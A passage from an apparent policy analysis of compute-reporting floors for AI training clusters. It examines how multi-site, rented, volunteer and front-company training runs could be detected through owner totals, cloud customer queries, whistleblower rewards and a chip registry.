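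The floor of 10^19 OP/s equals about 10,100 H100s, which draw about 14 megawatts. In 2024, Chaudhry suggested the 10^19 figure for all clusters.

In both single-owner cases, regardless of link speed, the company reports 1.6 × 10^20 OP/s at four sites and lists the same four sites in its plan for the run. In the tenant case, four cloud companies report one site each, and the developer has to list all four in its plan. The developer with two owned and two rented sites also has to list all four. In the cloud case, the company reports its capacity, but no developer reports a run there, so officials have no reason to treat the four sites as one project.

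Officials can also use the owner's total to check its list of sites. Suppose a company divides the 160,000 chips among 20 sites of 0.8 × 10^19 OP/s each. None is large enough to list, but the company must still report a total of 1.6 × 10^20 OP/s. Officials can subtract the listed sites from the total and ask the company where the rest is.

The volunteers are not covered, because each server's capacity is about 1/1,300 of the floor and, without a coordinator, nobody is planning the run. If a company designed the run, as Covenant AI did for Covenant-72B, the developer's duty could apply to that company.

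A tenant that doesn't report itself is harder to deal with, because officials would know about the four sites but not that one customer was using them all. They could ask each cloud company to name any customer that rents more than 10^19 OP/s, which would give them the customer total. By the same arithmetic as before, at most about 430 owners worldwide, besides the five largest, could have been above the floor at the start of 2026. The real number was surely much lower, so officials could ask all of them regularly.

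People inside the companies are another source of information, since a run across four sites involves engineers who know that the sites are being used together. Rahman recommends paying whistleblowers 10% to 30% of any resulting penalty, as the Securities and Exchange Commission does. The Senate has passed a bill to do this for violations of chip export controls, and Rahman suggests a parallel program for unreported training runs.

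An owner just below the floor could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about 290 days, which is slow enough to discourage most developers, but could complete one of 10^25 FLOP in 29 days. A government that adopted the European run threshold would need a floor of about 10^18 OP/s, or 1,000 H100s, to get the same protection, and it would have to keep lowering the floor as training became more efficient. The draft treaty allows such adjustments. In an emergency, the head of its technical body could immediately change the size of a reportable cluster for up to 30 days, after which the United States and China would both have to agree.

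A developer could also split a run among front companies. Three companies with 10,000 H100s each would all fall under the floor, and together they could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in a little under 100 days. If they conceal their common owner, neither half of the combined rule would reveal the run. The chips, servers and network would cost about $1.5 billion, so the sellers' records would show very large orders from three unfamiliar buyers. Officials would need a chip registry built from sales records that identifies each buyer's real owners to notice them.
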